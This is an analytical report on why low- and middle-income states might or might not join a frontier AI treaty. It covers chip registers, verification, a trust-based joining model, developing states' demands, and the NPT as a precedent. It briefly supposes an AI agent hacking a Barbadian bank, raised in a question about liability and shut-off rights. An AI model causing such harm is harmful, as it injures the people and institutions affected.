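# Trust, technology transfer and the willingness of less capable states to join a frontier AI treaty

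## What a frontier AI treaty would ask of states without frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build these systems. A frontier AI treaty would set binding limits on their training or use and give members some way to check on one another. Researchers have published several proposals, but no binding treaty exists. iTnews reported that the first government-level United Nations dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in July 2026, did not aim to produce one.

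Most states host no frontier AI developer, but a treaty would still need something from these non-frontier states, most of which are low- and middle-income countries. The treaty's sponsors, the powerful states that draft, finance or enforce it and that control the technology, would be the ones asking. In return, they could most obviously offer the technology itself or a share of the gains from it. Governments have tried to exchange technology for restraint before, over nuclear power, chemicals, pathogens, the ozone layer and the deep seabed, with mixed results. Whether such an exchange could work for AI depends first on what non-frontier states would have to give up.

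### What members would have to do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most demanding drafts. It aims to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A milder treaty would ask for less, so this draft's terms are best read as the upper end of what a non-frontier state might face.

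The draft starts with AI chips. It covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are processors for AI data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a well-funded university or a large bank could exceed this threshold. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and file a register of their location, type and quantity. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone wanting to move AI chips, even within the country, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body.

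Members would also open the declared sites to inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest that an inspection team should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. Inspecting declared sites is not enough, however. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification has to establish both that the declared chips are doing what their owners claim and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips elsewhere. The search for hidden chips has to cover every state that could hide them, including states with nothing to declare. Intelligence agencies can do part of this work from outside, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification needs some participation from the monitored countries.

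The draft would also require members to turn away some business. They would have to ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of AI training) in their jurisdiction, including runs by foreign companies renting space in a local data centre. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s would reach the lower threshold in about a week, so a government training a modest model in its national language could easily need permission from two foreign powers.

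Members would also enforce export rules to keep AI chips and chip-making equipment out of states outside the treaty. This would be almost no burden for a country with little trade in electronics, but a trading hub would have to police its own re-export business.

Giving up a future AI programme may be the heaviest obligation and the least visible at signature. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. A state with no plans to build frontier AI loses nothing this year, but it gives up the option to build it later. A government that hopes to have a national AI industry in ten years will value that option highly.

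How widely these burdens fall depends heavily on the size of the smallest cluster the treaty covers. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to the use of thousands of chips over several months. At that scale, most poor countries would have nothing to register, and membership would require only a promise and accepting an occasional visit. If the treaty covered clusters as small as 16 chips, nearly every government would need an office to keep track of where the country's AI hardware is.

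### Where the compute is

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is concentrated in very few countries. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, gives figures for 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world combined produced 13.

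These figures cover only known clusters, so they would not include a secret military facility. But the supply chain for the chips is more concentrated than their ownership. The panel identifies several steps in the chain where a single company holds 80% or more of the world market, including the most advanced lithography machines (ASML in Europe), leading-edge chip production (TSMC in East Asia) and AI chip design (Nvidia in the United States).

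*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) puts the continent's share of world data centre capacity below 1%. South Africa has 64 centres, Nigeria 28 and Kenya 19, and daily blackouts limit expansion in much of West and Central Africa. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes three groups drawn from a global census of cloud hardware: a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful AI capacity.

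A state may also host a data centre without controlling it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States to see which countries' laws apply to the operators. They conclude that building a centre locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if a foreign company runs it. Some of that 10% is therefore already subject to American or Chinese law.

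### Why their consent matters anyway

Two countries hold nine tenths of the listed capacity, and there is a serious case that the sponsors need no other states to join. Yi and colleagues point out that Washington could use American operators to regulate chips already installed abroad. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states and suppress dangerous AI development in the rest. If they are right, a small state's signature is welcome but not necessary.

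Data centres can move, and Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, expects technology companies to seek out permissive jurisdictions, as companies under regulation often do. Building in a new place does not take long. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier data centre that was built in around four months, and puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site at twelve months. Finke worries that a state outside the agreement that had been far behind could obtain enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start to build. Because the warning time is so short, Finke would let members withdraw from the treaty on four months' notice.

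Outsiders can also undercut members by continuing to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would lose its lead over the next closest actor in a couple of years. Past progress in algorithms has cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that trend continued for three years, the same result would take one twenty-seventh of the computation, and more countries could afford it.

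The strength of these arguments depends on the chip supply. As long as three or four companies control the key steps in chip production, sponsors can keep hardware from a would-be haven. Relocation is then mainly a threat from states that already have large stocks of chips or the money and connections to get them, so Saudi Arabia is a greater concern than Burundi. But some chips still get through via third countries, and stopping them requires customs officers and inspectors in countries whose governments have to agree to it.

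Legitimacy also matters, though it is harder to measure. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich industrial democracies, were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. The UN panel cites a similar count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions. Two powers could write the rules for everyone else and back them with sanctions, but they would then depend on officials in more than a hundred countries to look for hidden chips under a treaty those officials did not help write.

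### Signing, ratifying and complying

"Joining" a treaty covers three acts, and a state may perform one without the next.

A signature is usually the weakest form of commitment to a treaty. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing expresses a willingness to continue the process but does not establish consent to the obligations, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. In the meantime, the signatory must in good faith avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose. Consent normally comes later, through ratification. For a treaty among many states, a government typically ratifies by depositing a formal document with a central keeper such as the United Nations, according to Bradley's *Treaty Signature* (2011).

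Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that two years later only the European Union had deposited one. The article's explanation is that a government gets credit for supporting the convention when it signs, whereas ratifying may require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. This convention does not limit frontier AI, and its obligations are broad and flexible. A treaty with inspectors and chip registers would presumably take longer to ratify, unless governments were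 much more frightened.

The sponsors' real aim is compliance. Finke argues that in an agreement whose members cannot switch off each other's chips, the great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. A small state has more to fear from sanctions and lost supplies. It may also fail to comply unintentionally, for example by filing an inaccurate register because its ministry cannot tell an AI chip from a gaming card. The UN panel finds that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand the technology.

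### Not one bloc

Writers on AI governance often group these countries as "the Global South", a loose label for poorer and mostly formerly colonised states. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, argue against treating them as a unit. They sort states into four main types by what they can do with AI and what their governments want from it.

| Type | AI capability | What the government puts first | Examples |
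|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | AI for farming, health, schools and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Room for manoeuvre through non-binding regional rules | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium to high | Its own computing infrastructure and its own rules | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
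| External-embedding | Weak | Ready-made rules from the European Union, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific island and Caribbean states |

Cai and Guan treat the types as positions at a given moment, and a country may fit different types on different issues. They concede that Singapore, a high-income economy, fits awkwardly in any "South", and they prefer to call the two Gulf monarchies capital-driven hubs. They leave out a "high" tier because virtually no country in the group comes close to the United States or China in chips, models and capital together.

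Harsher critics of the label include the Indian strategist C. Raja Mohan, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Global South* (Hogan and Patrick, 2024), who says it "denies agency to individual countries by treating them as one bloc". Differences in income support his point. Burundi's output per person, at $259, is 3.9% of Colombia's. Hogan and Patrick still defend the term as the name of a shared grievance about who runs the world economy. A UN vote of December 2022 on a "new international economic order" is good evidence for their view, since rich and poor countries split almost exactly along the old North–South line. A treaty negotiator should probably expect these states to make similar speeches in the General Assembly but to ask in private for quite different things in return for joining.

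### The joining decision as a rule

Those prices can be put into a simple inequality. A non-frontier state joins if

pA + R − C > N

Here A is the value to the state of the access that the sponsors promise, whether to compute, models, training or money, and p is the state's own estimate of the probability that the sponsors will keep their promise. R is the added safety that depends on the state's own membership. C is the cost of its obligations, including any programme it forgoes. N is its outside option, meaning what it gets by staying out. A rival supplier's offer raises N, and a penalty on outsiders lowers it. Rearranging the condition for joining shows that p, the state's trust in the promise, must exceed (N + C − R) / A.

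Trust enters through p, which tends to be low because the two sides act at different times. The state declares its chips and shelves its plans early, while the sponsors deliver over years and have less reason to continue once they have what they wanted. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that the other side will be free, and may be tempted, to break later.

R counts only the benefit that depends on a state's own signature, so it is small even though it looks as if it should be the largest term. If frontier AI endangers all of humanity, as Finke assumes, then a treaty that restrains American and Chinese laboratories is worth a great deal to the people of Senegal, but they receive nearly all of that protection whether or not Senegal signs. If the treaty is worth 200 to Senegal when it signs and 195 when it doesn't, R is the difference, 5.

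This is a public goods problem. Understanding the risks better makes a government value the treaty more, but does much less to strengthen its own reason to sign. That weakens Scher and colleagues' expectation that other countries will sign once they understand the risks better. R is larger for a state that could host a major data centre, or one whose refusal would lead its neighbours to refuse. It would also be much larger for the last few states whose ratifications the treaty needed to take effect.

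*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models treaty entry as a choice facing two rivals in an AI race. With plausible values, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might prefer the treaty, because it fears the catastrophe that the race could cause. If the leader still hesitates, the laggard can offer concessions. With a non-frontier state, the leaders have to offer the concessions instead, and fear of catastrophe does little to persuade that state to join.

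To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, let A = 100, R = 5, C = 30 and N = 20. The state joins if 100p + 5 − 30 > 20, that is, if p exceeds 0.45. It can therefore sign even if it thinks the promise is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

If a rival supplier offers the same state chips without requiring it to join the treaty, N rises to 50 and the threshold rises to 0.75. If the sponsors punish outsiders, for example by denying them chips as Scher and colleagues propose, and N falls to −10, the threshold drops to 0.15. The state would then sign even if it had little trust in the treaty's promises. At N = 75 or more, even complete trust would not persuade it to join.

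The threshold varies between types of state in the same way. It is 0.95 for an ambitious country that has a programme to lose and several potential partners, so that C and N are both 50. For a small island state with C = 10 and N = 20, it is 0.25. The signatures that would protect the treaty are the hardest to get, and the easiest come from states that could never have hosted a frontier data centre.

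A sponsor facing low trust might deliver some of the access early, which could persuade a state to sign but would not secure its compliance afterwards. Suppose half the access, worth 50, arrives at signature. The condition for signing becomes 50 + 50p + 5 − 30 > 20, which holds even if p is zero. Once the state has signed, it keeps that 50 whatever it does. If the costs still lie ahead and N is still 20, it will go on complying only if 50p + 5 − 30 > 20, which means p above 0.9.

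That result assumes the sponsor cannot take back the first half. This is a fair assumption for trained engineers, or for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but not for access to a foreign data centre, which the supplier can end. A state that would lose the first 50 by quitting has reason to keep complying at any p. The UN panel calls the supplier's leverage "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", and a government that sees it would be subject to that power may add it to C before signing.

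## What developing states have asked for in AI talks since 2024

No frontier AI treaty exists, so no government has had to say what it would want in return for joining one. But developing states have used UN resolutions, summit declarations and speeches for more than two years to set out what they want from AI. These statements are the best available guide to what such governments would count as valuable access, the A in the joining rule. They also give some idea of whether these governments fear the technology. None of the documents is binding, so a government could endorse one and give up almost nothing.

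### From New York to Bridgetown

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on AI capacity building. Capacity building covers the training, institutions and infrastructure that let a state use, test or regulate a technology. The resolution also mentions technology transfer, a stronger promise, but only on mutually agreed terms. This standard UN wording leaves the technology's owner free to refuse.

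Two months later UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. They promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. Participants at the Paris AI summit reaffirmed both promises in a February 2025 statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). In December 2025 UN members were still encouraging stronger partnerships on AI capacity building for developing countries (UN News, 2025). The main request had barely changed in a year and a half, probably because it had produced few results.

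India hosted the next large summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-six countries endorsed the resulting New Delhi Declaration. They included the United States and China, so the text presumably required little of either. According to The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), the declaration's premise is that humanity should share AI equitably rather than let a few hold it all.

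The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as its four priorities, according to IISD (2026), a research institute on sustainable development. He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which preceded the scientific panel, had counted 118 absent countries. The two figures measure slightly different things, but both amount to more than half of the UN's 193 members.

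By September AI was a standard subject for leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly in New York. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, counted 128 delegations that raised it, up from five four years earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries had raised it, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Both counts combine speeches asking for data centres with speeches warning of catastrophe, so neither shows what the speakers wanted.

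In November Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with no plan to negotiate a text. At the summit, Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year. Gill had told reporters beforehand that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

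### Six demands

Developing states have made six kinds of request across these meetings. Some are for transfer, meaning technology or the money to buy it. Others are for influence over the rules or protection from harm.

| Demand | Kind | Its most concrete form so far |
|---|---|---|
| A voice in rule-making | Influence | A seat for every state in the Global Dialogue |
| Compute | Transfer | Regional pools of AI chips |
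| Money | Transfer | A $3 billion global fund |
| Skills and data | Transfer | Training centres, and data in local languages |
| The ability to test models | Protection, which depends on some transfer | An evaluation body proposed for the BRICS countries |
| Control over deployed systems | Protection | A buyer's right to shut a system off |

Developing states have asked for a voice in setting AI rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries cannot be "reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She objected just as strongly to their receiving standards they had little part in shaping. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, also warned of dependence on technologies and rules from elsewhere.

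Influence is the easiest of the six for sponsors to supply, because they can grant a seat without giving up any chips. It could still benefit the recipient, since a state that helps to write a treaty can argue for a higher chip threshold or fewer inspections to reduce its own burden. But a seat at a large annual meeting may bring little influence. Writing from an Asia-Pacific perspective just before the Geneva meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) asked in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* for a short list of workstreams, named leaders from every region, a reporting cycle and a formal way to submit evidence. Without these, they expected a well-attended event that governments would then ignore.

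**Compute and money.** Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told a summit in Bridgetown that every country should have the chance to "build, test and use" AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Building costs the most of the three because it requires chips, electricity and engineers. A country can use AI with an internet connection and a subscription, which companies are keen to sell. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same summit that AI needed to spread faster in the global South.

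Leaders of the BRICS countries also called for wider access to AI resources when they met in New Delhi in September. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The leaders' declaration is also called the New Delhi Declaration, but it is separate from the February one.

Developing states want money mostly to pay for the other things on the list. At the February summit, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to build skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The figure came from the head of the UN, so it may not match what governments would ask for in a treaty negotiation.

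In a brief released the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel stressed the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, although more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations needed to catch up. Developing countries have something to trade, because only their speakers can produce data in these languages. This also explains some of their suspicion. ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution* (2026) warns that the global South could end up supplying data and buying products while others design and govern the technology.

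**The ability to test.** Bąk and colleagues describe regulators in Southeast Asia who cannot evaluate a frontier model and procurement offices that cannot check an algorithm for bias. They want governments to treat capacity building as the foundation of AI governance, not as a side issue of development aid, as it has usually been. Gill made a similar point, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which found that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams for events such as cyberattacks and low-income countries have six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most probably have no team.

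Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, took this demand furthest by proposing at the BRICS summit that the group set up its own international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. Such a body would matter to a frontier AI treaty because a government that cannot test models itself could have evaluators it trusted check whether AI is dangerous enough to justify chip registers and inspectors. Without them, it has to take the word of the treaty's sponsors, some of whom would gain commercially if fewer countries built AI.

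**Control over deployed systems.** An interviewer at Bridgetown asked Mottley whether a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both and added that the switch "has to be a condition of the sale".

The two halves of that answer cover different dangers. A right to shut off a purchased system helps when the system misbehaves inside a Barbadian ministry or hospital, though each use of that right also deprives the ministry or hospital of the system. The right does not help against an agent that someone runs from another country. In that case, Barbados would need compensation or the help of the state where the company operates. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, Barbados could switch off its own copy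 without asking a vendor, but it would have no control over copies held by others.

Mottley's switch would let the buyer end the service. The supplier would keep its own power to withdraw computing, which worries the UN panel. Barbados alone probably could not get any company to accept this condition, because the island has fewer than 300,000 people and a company could decline to sell there. A group of states that bought on the same terms would have a better chance. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, suggested something similar in a video message to the summit, arguing that companies should have to agree to the principles of France's Paris Call on AI security before they gain access to markets.

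### What is on offer, and what has money behind it

Only one of the three main offers is in operation. This is the UN's network for cooperation on AI capacity building, which now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Guterres gave no budget for the network and no number of people trained, so it is hard to tell how much help a country gets. Training is the weakest form of transfer on the list, although a sponsor cannot take it back, as it could with access to a data centre abroad.

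The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building is still a proposal. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that the aim is to collect about $3 billion in initial pledges, but that the closing declaration at Bridgetown names no donors and contains no firm financial commitments. This was nine months after Guterres announced the figure in New Delhi and five weeks before his term as Secretary-General was due to end. His successor may or may not adopt the idea. After the climate finance promises of the past fifteen years, developing states have reason not to count on the money until they receive it.

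Guterres called the $3 billion less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, it would give each about $23 million. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 740 Nvidia H100 chips if a country spent nothing on buildings, electricity or staff. This is enough for a university programme or a modest national-language model, but far too little for a frontier AI company.

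The third offer, regional pools of chips, is a sensible response to that arithmetic. Participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly give countries a basic level of computing power through pools shared with their neighbours. Berliner Zeitung stresses that this too is only a proposal. Sharing would cut the cost per country, but each member would depend on the pool's host as well as the chip supplier.

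The pools would also fit poorly with a strict treaty. If ten countries combined their shares of the fund, they could buy about 7,400 chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would subject a pool of that size to monitoring, and a training run using the whole pool could exceed the draft's upper limit in under two days. Sponsors could supply the chips subject to inspections or limits on training, but either way the recipients would not be fully free to build on their own terms.

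### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the text that comes closest to linking restraint with access. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the two-page statement on 21 September 2026. It makes three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". UN members should explore creating an international institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

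Støre compared the possible institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement itself calls on governments only to "explore" the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement does not create an agency, set thresholds or make testing compulsory.

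Before the numbered requests, the signatories promise to address risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This is weaker than a promise to narrow the gap, which is already very large in computing power. The signatories would keep their promise even if no country's access changed. "Access to the benefits" could also mean cheap subscriptions as easily as chips. The numbered requests cover only one of the six demands, the ability to test, and include nothing on compute or money.

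A promise about the gap would also carry more weight if it came from the governments that control the technology. None of the first signatories hosts a leading frontier AI company, and the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards are mostly consumers of AI, as Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* observes in its retelling of a Wall Street Journal report. Norway can pay for evaluators in Nairobi, but it cannot give Kenya access to an American model or an export licence for American chips.

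The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at its launch. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told the UN the next day that new structures of global governance should not hold the technology back. China has been promoting its own Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation. The United States and China had both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration seven months earlier, so they were willing to endorse shared benefits in general terms but not to accept outside oversight.

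The first list had 22 names, from 20 states and the European Commission. Most of the states are rich. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye were the only others outside the high-income group or close to its threshold. Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed; they are wealthy, but writers often count them as part of the global South. No government from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed at the start, and neither did any of the world's poorest countries. The absent states included India and Brazil, which both want their own computing infrastructure and rules.

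A state's absence is not necessarily a refusal. Støre and Stubb seem to have gathered support quickly and informally, and a leader outside their circle may have heard about it late. Støre recalled that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, answered a text message within ten minutes. By 20 November the number of states had risen from 20 to 32, with the European Commission still on the list. Mottley said participants at Bridgetown urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, also connected the summit to the Call, while the ministry's account put more weight on sharing AI's benefits evenly.

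### Do they want access, or do they fear the risks?

A sceptical sponsor might conclude that developing states mainly want the technology and see safety as a rich-country concern that they can demand something in return for addressing. Considerable evidence supports this view. Three of the six demands are for technology transfer, and developing states have made them since 2024. Even at the Bridgetown safety summit, one of the two roundtables dealt with access, inclusion and languages, and much of the final call was about investment in the global South. Bąk and colleagues concede that discussion of catastrophic and existential risk has barely begun in their region, where policymakers are struggling to keep up with foreign AI.

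But the desire for access cannot explain everything these governments have said. In May 2024, before most of the requests for compute, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement at the AI summit in Seoul. They agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for example if it gave meaningful help to someone developing chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories, including Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, none of which received chips for signing.

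Signing required nothing of states, and summit guests tend to sign out of politeness. Requests that would make access slower or more expensive are better evidence. Mottley's shut-off right is one, since a vendor would charge for it or might refuse to sell. Ramaphosa's evaluation body is another, since a president who only wanted AI quickly would have little reason to propose testing it first. Kenya signed both the Seoul statement and the first version of the Call for Control, more than two years apart. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation, as reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

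It seems more likely that many of these governments are afraid, but of more immediate harms than the sponsors have in mind. Briceño warned of exposed critical systems and lost jobs. Mottley was answering a question about a hacked bank. Gill told Goldberg that debates about AI risk focus too much on a few laboratories in the United States and China, when harm can arise wherever someone deploys AI without safeguards. Models already on sale can hack a bank, so a treaty that halted the training of larger models would leave most of these problems unsolved.

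In the speeches and declarations of these two years, developing states ask companies to submit to testing and powerful states to share what they have, but they do not offer to register their own chips, admit inspectors or give up a future AI programme. The verifying institution in the Call for Control might one day require such things of Kenya and South Africa, but their leaders have so far agreed only to explore the idea of one. Their support for control is evidence that they take the risks seriously, but only weak evidence that they would accept the obligations of a frontier AI treaty.

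Sponsors can still use the fear of local harm to persuade states to sign. They could offer help after an attack, a place in an evaluation network and a shut-off clause in contracts only to members, which would raise R, the safety that depends on a state's own signature. Incident warnings would be harder to limit to members, because if an AI agent is breaking into banks, the sponsors will want every bank to know, including those in countries that refused to sign.

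## The nuclear non-proliferation treaty: who accepted the bargain, who refused, and why

In the 1960s governments had to decide how much restraint they would accept in exchange for access to nuclear technology. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. All but a handful of states now belong, so the NPT is probably the most encouraging precedent for a treaty under which a few powers keep a dangerous technology and everyone else does without it.

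### A text written by two rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the 18-country disarmament committee in Geneva that was supposed to negotiate the treaty. The two chairs submitted separate drafts in 1965. That November the UN General Assembly asked for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, but the chairs then worked out the core of the text in private. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's once-secret history of the talks, ACDA (2025), the United States did not consult its allies on the wording. When West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, learned that the two countries had agreed, he publicly attacked the chief American negotiator, William Foster. The chairs presented identical drafts in August 1967 and afterwards refused to reopen the two central articles.

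The treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons and bars non-nuclear members from making or acquiring them. The ban covers any nuclear explosive device, even one for civil engineering. Non-nuclear members must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting material from civil plants to weapons, a duty the treaty did not place on the nuclear powers. The Soviet Union refused to have inspectors on its territory, while the United States and Britain volunteered to open their nuclear sites, except those that mattered directly to national security.

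Some non-nuclear states had far more influence than others. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries already had a shared inspection system, Euratom, and did not want a second set of inspectors. Their objections held up the inspection article for about a year, and they won the right to negotiate with the IAEA as a group. President Lyndon Johnson later joked that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty", according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). West Germany was one of the countries the sponsors most feared might build a bomb, so its objections carried more weight than Ethiopia's or Burma's.

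The treaty's sponsors wanted the rest of the world to sign. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) contains American memoranda in which officials worried about other countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The sponsors responded to that fear mainly with assurances about civil nuclear technology and disarmament.

### How Mexico's amendments lost their force

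The bargaining began in September 1967 at a meeting in Geneva, where Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a stronger article on peaceful technology and new articles on peaceful nuclear explosions and disarmament. At the same meeting the American negotiator, Adrian Fisher, explained his government's plan for an anti-missile system. Non-aligned delegates concluded that the nuclear powers would go on arming while the treaty restricted everyone else, which gave them a reason to distrust its sponsors.

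| Article | Mexico's proposal, September 1967 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| IV, peaceful technology | States able to help "have the duty to contribute" | They "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
| V, peaceful explosions | Nuclear powers "shall provide adequate means and facilities" | All members undertake "to take appropriate measures" to make the benefits available |
| VI, disarmament | Nuclear powers negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a list of measures | All members negotiate "in good faith on effective measures", without the list |

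American diplomats sent Mexico's text for Article IV home in a State Department telegram of 18 September. They judged the word "duty" unacceptable, and the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, agreed. By November, another State Department telegram carried the softer wording. Castañeda suggested "shall contribute" as a compromise, but Fisher insisted on "cooperate" and Castañeda did not press the point. The difference matters because a supplier can break a duty to contribute by doing nothing, whereas cooperation depends on terms that both sides accept. The final article goes further than the November draft by covering equipment and materials as well as information, and by mentioning the needs of developing areas.

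The sponsors rejected proposals that would have made the benefits of Article IV specific. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, wanted the nuclear powers to sell fuel below the market price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN fund for developing countries. Washington thought this "too high a price to pay", according to ACDA, and the Soviet Union disliked it too. Brazil proposed putting savings from disarmament into a similar fund, and Italy asked for a guaranteed right to obtain nuclear material. The final article specified no quantity, price or date, so it would be very hard to show that a supplier had broken it.

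Article V dealt with peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use in large construction projects. A device for such work can also serve as a bomb, so the superpowers would not let other members own one. They offered to carry out the explosions as a service and to leave research and development costs out of the price. Ethiopia's delegate worried about monopoly pricing, and an American negotiator promised foreign customers the same rates as domestic ones.

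Article V is the part of the treaty most like today's AI market. A state can renounce nuclear weapons and still run reactors, but a capable AI model, like a peaceful nuclear explosive, may have civil and military uses that nobody can separate. A company that sells access to its model but keeps the trained parameters makes much the same offer as Article V, since the customer gets the results and stays dependent on the supplier.

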